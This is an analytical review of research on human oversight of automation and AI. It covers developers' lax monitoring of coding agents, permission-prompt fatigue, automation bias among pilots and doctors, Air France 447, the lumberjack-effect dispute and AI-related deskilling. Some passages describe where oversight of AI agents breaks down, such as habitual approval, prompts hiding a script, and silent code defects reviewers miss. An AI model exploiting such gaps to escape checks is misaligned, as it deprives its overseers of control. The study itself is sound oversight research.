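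Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The paper suggests they had a sensible reason, since they gave agents small tasks and tested the results afterwards. This works if the tests are good, but a person who only reviews finished work has to find mistakes without having seen how they arose.

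Many tools try to keep people involved by asking for permission before an agent acts. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were rushed. The paper warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. This problem is somewhat different from the one in the 1993 experiments, where supervisors rarely had to respond to the engine routine. Here, people get so many permission requests that the requests become meaningless to them.

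*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to make a decision, for example because it showed a harmless-looking command that ran a hidden script. Because the paper started from reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval saved time without doing harm.

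*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the older monitoring experiments. It began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, whose descriptions fit the attentional account well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, so the competing task doesn't have to be part of the job. Many also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher, as Moray would expect. Some knew they were checking too little, while others realized it only afterwards. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but the interviews left it unclear how long such renewed care lasts.

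The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze, heart activity and actions on the computer. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective in a way the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

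Some of these misses had causes other than complacency. Some participants checked the code, but in a generic way that couldn't reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An engine gauge shows a fault to anyone who looks, whereas a defect in a program may appear only when someone runs the right test. For work like this, counting how often people check is not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a more direct approach, measuring how well people's oversight of an agent works in practice.

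## Why people accept wrong advice from a machine

A supervisor may follow a machine's wrong advice because they never checked the gauge that contradicts it. But people also follow wrong advice when the contrary evidence is on the same screen. Psychologists measured both errors in a flight simulation in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from AI.

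### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint, which happened 100 times in all.

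Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid did not announce six of the events, and on six others it gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which to believe.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong directives. Only one of them followed none of the six, and 23% followed them all.

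These students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People can therefore rely too much on a machine while underestimating it, and correcting their beliefs about its average reliability may not help.

The 1999 paper's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the NASA report's figures for the whole session favor the aid:

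| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two figures for the wrong directives are inferred from the error count and the totals. Compared with students without the aid, its users handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. The comparison isn't quite even, because any response to an unannounced event counted as a success, even pressing the wrong button. This may be why students without the aid seem to have done better on the six unannounced events (97%) than on the other 88 (82%).

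### Professional pilots

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

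In a separate experiment that Aviation Today cites, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed faults shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A pilot may therefore honestly report having checked when no confirming evidence existed, so interviews after an incident are weak evidence of why someone followed the machine. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

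### Why people follow the machine

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in how people handle evidence that the machine is wrong. People may not look at the evidence because they want to save effort, or they may look at it but trust the machine more because they see it as an authority. They may also anchor on the machine's answer and adjust it too little, or look only for signs that the machine is right.

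Skitka tried to distinguish failing to look at information that conflicts with a computer from seeing it and discounting it, by giving 200 students written scenarios that included both sides of the conflict. In one, a flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The scenario also gave the reliability of each source. Students scored +1 for each choice that followed the computer and −1 for each that followed the gauges. The average was 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor, so students had no general preference for the computer. When the two sources in the aircraft scenario differed in reliability, most students chose the more reliable one.

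Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check other sources, rather than checking and discounting them. This is reasonable evidence for the effort explanation, but a written question removes most of what makes checking hard, such as a joystick that needs constant attention. People also differed in ways that the averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario, some students consistently leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges, so some people may well treat a computer as an authority.

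Students in the scenarios also favored action. In the reactor scenario, they tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, whether the computer (an average of +0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). The aid in the flight task always recommended doing something, so some students who followed its wrong directives may have favored action rather than machines.

Saving effort is a less convincing explanation when checking takes only a glance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells. When 60% of the cells were dark, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice about these images, the error rate rose to 35%, or 32% among people who had been warned that the AI could err. The evidence against the advice was in the image itself, so participants who followed the advice either barely looked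 at the image or deferred to the AI despite what they saw. The error rates don't distinguish between these two explanations.

In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, neither an instruction that they must verify every directive nor the word "Verify" beside each one reduced errors. Explaining the two types of error to students lowered the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, which fits another explanation, social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task. Aviation Today reports the researchers' suggestion that people may also loaf when their teammate is a computer. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that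 question after the task, when some may have been looking for an excuse.

People may defer to any adviser that seems competent, so some of what researchers call automation bias may not be specific to automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

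Confirmation seeking is the hardest of these explanations to assess. The pilots' false memories are consistent with it, but those memories could also have formed after the decision. A better test would record which evidence people look up after receiving advice, and whether that evidence could have proved the advice wrong.

### Radiologists given wrong AI readings

Medicine has the best measurements of automation bias in any critical service. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had prepared but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

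*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, which they read both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows how often mammogram readers chose the right rating, and how often aneurysm readers called these falsely marked scans unremarkable:

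| Experience | Mammograms, AI right | Mammograms, AI wrong | Brain scans, without AI | Brain scans, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The large gap in the mammogram results doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because no radiologist read the images without AI. Part of the gap may exist because right advice improved accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, for example, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40.

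The brain scan study did include an unaided comparison, and its results match the mammogram results for inexperienced readers but not for very experienced ones, whose ratings of the brain scans did not change. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study is weak evidence that experience gives full protection. The mammogram experiment was also small, and its AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

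People can also make mistakes because an AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that it influenced where they looked as well as how they judged what they saw.

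### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

Checking a diagnosis from a language model takes more work than looking again at a marked spot on a scan. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave them 75 minutes to work through six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of the cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

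The doctors who received some faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They also named the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% versus 90.5%). If the reasoning scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three faulty ones, the loss was about 28 points per faulty case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group looked at the advice.

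The trial compares good advice with partly bad advice. As Sánchez points out, it doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group. It also doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, because nobody worked without it.

In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors could consult a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again had serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice based on the judgment of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two signals separately, but the case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause, since a doctor can't use a benchmark average to identify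 the three cases with errors.

### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model, including its natural errors. The experts had limited time for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumor cells.

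AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. These switches were no more common under time pressure, but they produced estimates further from the truth, and the experts relied more on the AI.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, not of the AI's errors, so it can't be compared with the mammogram figures. It may also include experts who would have changed their estimates without the AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens.

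The researchers also measured anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own initial estimate did, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

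Giving advice a weight of about half can be reasonable. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually beats either one, and Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. The statistical model could also show influence where there was none. If an expert ignored the AI and estimated afresh, the new estimate and the AI's would still tend to be near the truth and therefore near each other. The increase under time pressure is better evidence of influence, though a less careful second look could also affect the model's results.

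### Experience, workload and time

Experience reduced reliance on AI in the pathology experiment and reduced the harm from wrong advice in both imaging experiments. But experts who rely less on AI also benefit less when it is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of detecting collapsed lungs on chest images, cites research in which AI helped the most junior readers most. In the study's own data, however, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can also gain a lot.

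Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates had relied on it more. A doctor's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is therefore a poor sign that the doctor has checked it.

The evidence on time pressure conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which it increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. The evidence on workload is also mixed. Most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but the bias has also appeared in people doing a single task, perhaps because the advice was hard to verify. In the 1999 flight experiment, the aid did not make the work feel easier or improve joystick tracking, so there was no clear sign that the students who missed events had shifted their effort to tracking.

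Systematic reviews give a rough idea of how common the problem is in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, incorrect decision support raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Both reviews predate language models, and most of the systems they covered were much less capable than current AI.

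### When overriding the machine lowers accuracy

If a machine is right more often than the person using it, a person who overrides it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

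Doctors have shown the same pattern with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own.

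The trial did not measure why the advantage was lost, so distrust may not explain all of it. Some doctors may have written poor prompts, and others may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 75. Both are right in 70 cases, only the model in 20, only the doctor in five, and neither in five. Someone who always knew which to believe would get 95 right. If the doctor corrects the model in all five cases where only the doctor is right, but also overrides it in half of the 20 where only the model is right, they get 85. To beat the model alone, the doctor has to correct its mistakes more often than they override its right answers.

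Knowing when to override a model gets harder as models improve. If a model is right in 97 of 100 cases and a doctor is right in 75, there might be 23 cases in which only the model is right and one in which only the doctor is. The doctor should then override the model in only one of those 24 cases, and will need a specific reason to pick that one, such as something the patient said that the model never received.

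Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and included only one randomized trial of whether a language model improves doctors' open-ended diagnosis, which used GPT-4. Current models are much stronger, so unaided doctors are probably a worse alternative than they were in 2024. But written cases make a model look more capable than it is, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

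AI has helped more with narrower tasks. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can easily check a marked area of an image, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the checking rule, since people have less reason to check when checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the job themselves.

### Harm per error and net harm

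Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice can measure what happens when the advice is wrong, but not whether people are better off with the AI, because that also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much it helps the rest of the time.

Imagine doctors who diagnose 80% of cases correctly alone. With AI, they get 92% right when it is right but only 40% when it is wrong. Each AI error therefore lowers their accuracy by 40 points, however rare such errors are. Over 1,000 cases, the number of correct diagnoses would be:

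| | AI wrong in 3% of cases | AI wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 800 | 800 |
| Doctors with AI, where AI is right | 892 | 644 |
| Doctors with AI, where AI is wrong | 12 | 120 |
| Doctors with AI, total | 904 | 764 |

An AI that is wrong in 3% of cases is a large benefit, but one that is wrong in 30%, the rate in the main set of mammograms, does net harm. The benefit and harm cancel out at an error rate of about 23%.

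The break-even rate varies widely between tasks. In the 1999 flight experiment, the aid failed on 12% of events and would have stopped being useful at about 20%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-ray images gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, the AI would have had to be wrong in over 70% of cases before it stopped helping them. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have limited the loss.

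This arithmetic assumes that people respond to an AI error in the same way however rare such errors are. They may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as people searching for rare targets do. But in the example with a 3% error rate, doctors who caught none of the AI's errors would still get 892 cases right.

Trials in ordinary practice measure the net effect directly. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their scan-reading workload fell by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. These results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment, since readers can miss more of the cancers that an AI misses and still find more cancers overall. The trial did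 not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example with a 3% error rate, the AI prevents about 116 wrong diagnoses and causes 12. If the ones it causes are ten times as harmful on average, perhaps because it tends to miss emergencies, patients are slightly worse off with it even though their doctors are right more often.

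## What happens when the machine fails and a person must take over

When a machine stops working completely, a person has to do its job, usually at short notice and often in the same conditions that made it fail. By contrast, a doctor who spots a wrong answer from an AI can ignore it and carry on.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge set out the classic argument about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that are too hard to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

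Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. A practiced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a rusty one overcorrects, waits to see the effect and may set the process swinging back and forth. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the operator needs more skill than the job required before automation.

The operator also has to work out what to do. People learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results, and they most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

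An operator who takes over needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. The problem may also have gone unnoticed because the machine compensated for it until it no longer could.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Automation can still make a service safer overall, even if operators become worse at handling emergencies. If it cuts emergencies from 100 a year to 10, and operators mishandle 20% of them instead of 5%, the number mishandled falls from five to two.

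### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over.

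The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding its pitch and thrust roughly steady would have kept it safe. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The stall warning at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

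The warning system made the stall harder to recognize. Once the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings used for the stall warning as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The co-pilots had to take over without warning, in a rare situation, and work out what was happening while flying by hand. But they may never have had the skills they needed, rather than having lost them. The BEA found that neither had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The BEA also reviewed earlier cases in which A330s and the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings, and those crews had kept control. The accident shows how badly a takeover can go, but it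 is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### Losing track within minutes

A person can lose situation awareness in a single session, long before their skills fade. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system's role ranged from giving advice to making the decisions itself, and some participants worked without it. The system then failed, and all participants had to decide without it.

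People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They knew the basic facts about the journey as well as the others did, but their situation awareness was lower because they understood less of what those facts meant for the decision. The problem was smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working something out to watching a machine do it. If so, complacency is only part of the problem, because an operator can read every gauge on schedule and still not understand the situation well enough to take over. But the experiment measured decision times on a fairly simple task, so it can't show how much worse a trained crew would handle an emergency.

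### Does a higher degree of automation make failures worse?

If people lose track of a situation because the thinking is automated, more automation should make failures harder to handle. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this by pooling 18 studies. Each study varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task, along with either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure.

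With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went beyond analyzing information to choosing what to do.

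Even if the effect is real, a higher degree of automation may still be the better choice. Suppose it reduces routine errors from 10 to 4 per 1,000 tasks but raises the chance that the operator mishandles a failure of the automation from 30% to 60%. If the automation fails once in 1,000 tasks, the operator makes six fewer routine errors and, on average, 0.3 more errors after a failure. The extra automation is worthwhile unless an error after a failure is at least 20 times as harmful as a routine one, as it might well be in a nuclear plant.

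#### The nuclear simulator experiment

Few of the 18 studies involved professionals doing realistic work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open during a routine test, and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. A further disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown then exposed the same fault again.

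Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The expected changes in workload and in performance after the failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be careful about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* reports an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming situation awareness or performance after a failure. But the statistics imply that only about six people took part. Most were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

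#### The objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim. Their main objection is that the valve failed, not the computer support. An aid that helps a crew follow procedures might well help it deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, for example by shutting down or recommending the wrong step.

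This objection is mostly right, although the distinction is less clear than it sounds. The stuck valve kept the automated procedure from moving to its next step, so the crew did lose some of its help. A critic who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues accepted in 2024 that this kind of failure was realistic. Air France 447 is similar, since the probes failed first and the autopilot then disconnected. But an aid that visibly stops is easier to deal with than one that gives wrong instructions while appearing to work, and the experiment included only the first kind.

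Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study's researchers answered that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for this type of work, and that theirs drew on an earlier measure based on eye movements. That is a fair reason to try the measure, but the finding that awareness rose still rests on indirect evidence collected after each scenario.

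The operators themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. The researchers later suggested that the reports could also reflect unfamiliarity with a new system.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off. It could still show whether crews handled failures worse, which is the part of the dispute that matters most for safety.

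With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. To address this, the researchers added data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They put this analysis's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. That figure assumes an effect of a particular size, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller one.

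#### The exchange in 2024

The dispute resumed in 2024, in a journal issue with 15 commentaries on how to define an automation failure. Critics added that crews probably expected another stuck valve after the first scenario, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them. The researchers replied that the crews were dealing with several problems at once, and that many did not find the right response, or found it in one scenario and were slow to use it in the next.

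The two sides also disagreed about what the lumberjack effect claims. The nuclear researchers expected it to hold in any workplace, so a few realistic studies without the effect would be strong evidence against it. Their critics said the effect only makes failures more likely to go badly, and pointed to accidents involving experienced crews. Those accidents show that professionals can fall out of the loop, but not that a lower degree of automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

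The other realistic studies are inconclusive. In one, 20 air traffic controllers used an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse with it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

The lumberjack effect therefore holds on average in mostly simple experiments, and Endsley and Kiris's results suggest a plausible cause. Nobody has shown that the effect applies to every complex workplace or measured how large it is among professional crews. The nuclear experiment is decent evidence that automating procedures need not make a crew worse at handling a fault in the plant. A better test would give many licensed crews an aid that sometimes recommends the wrong step, and measure both their routine work and their response to the error.

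### Losing skill over months and years

Operators regain situation awareness once they have caught up with events, but a lost skill takes longer to recover, and they may not know it is gone.

#### Pilots

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

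The crew of Air France 447 had to fly the aircraft by hand and also work out what had failed and what the aircraft was doing. The second task was arguably harder, and practice at steering by hand would not necessarily have helped with it.

Manual control can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. A pilot can become less precise and still fly safely, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so some of the differences may have existed before automation had any effect.

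#### Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors perform without this help once they are used to it.

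Four Polish centers introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. It was switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

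Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI contributed to it.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centers without AI, so another change that winter may explain the drop. Sánchez lists the season, longer-term trends and differences between patients as possible causes. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not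 adjust for.

The drop may also have been a change of habit rather than a loss of skill, which might make it quicker to reverse. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for decades, especially when the doctors still worked without AI on many days. They may have become used to waiting for the AI to mark a spot, and searched less actively when it was off. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, which is reassuring, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

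Even if AI caused the whole drop, patients overall could be better off with it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. A clinic where both figures held would find adenomas in more patients than before if it used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before.

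#### The Norwegian follow-up

A prospective Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, which correlates with adenoma detection but is not the same measure.

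| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors, larger polyps | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors, larger polyps | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but this advantage did not clearly last once the AI was removed. Their detection rate stayed higher than at the start, though the later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

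This result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two. AI did not improve their detection rate while they used it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

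The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* similarly describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about AI in colonoscopy. The research as a whole makes a large, general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. It provides less evidence about doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the start, the group Bainbridge's argument gives most reason to worry about. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

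### How many plants could run by hand?

A whole organization can also lose the ability to work without its machines, for example when the last people who know the manual procedure retire. In a survey published in November 2026, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure*).

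Of the 696 people surveyed, 15% said their organization was fully capable of this, 34% said it was partially capable, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said it was not capable. These figures reflect what respondents believed, so the true share of organizations that are fully capable may be higher or lower than 15%.

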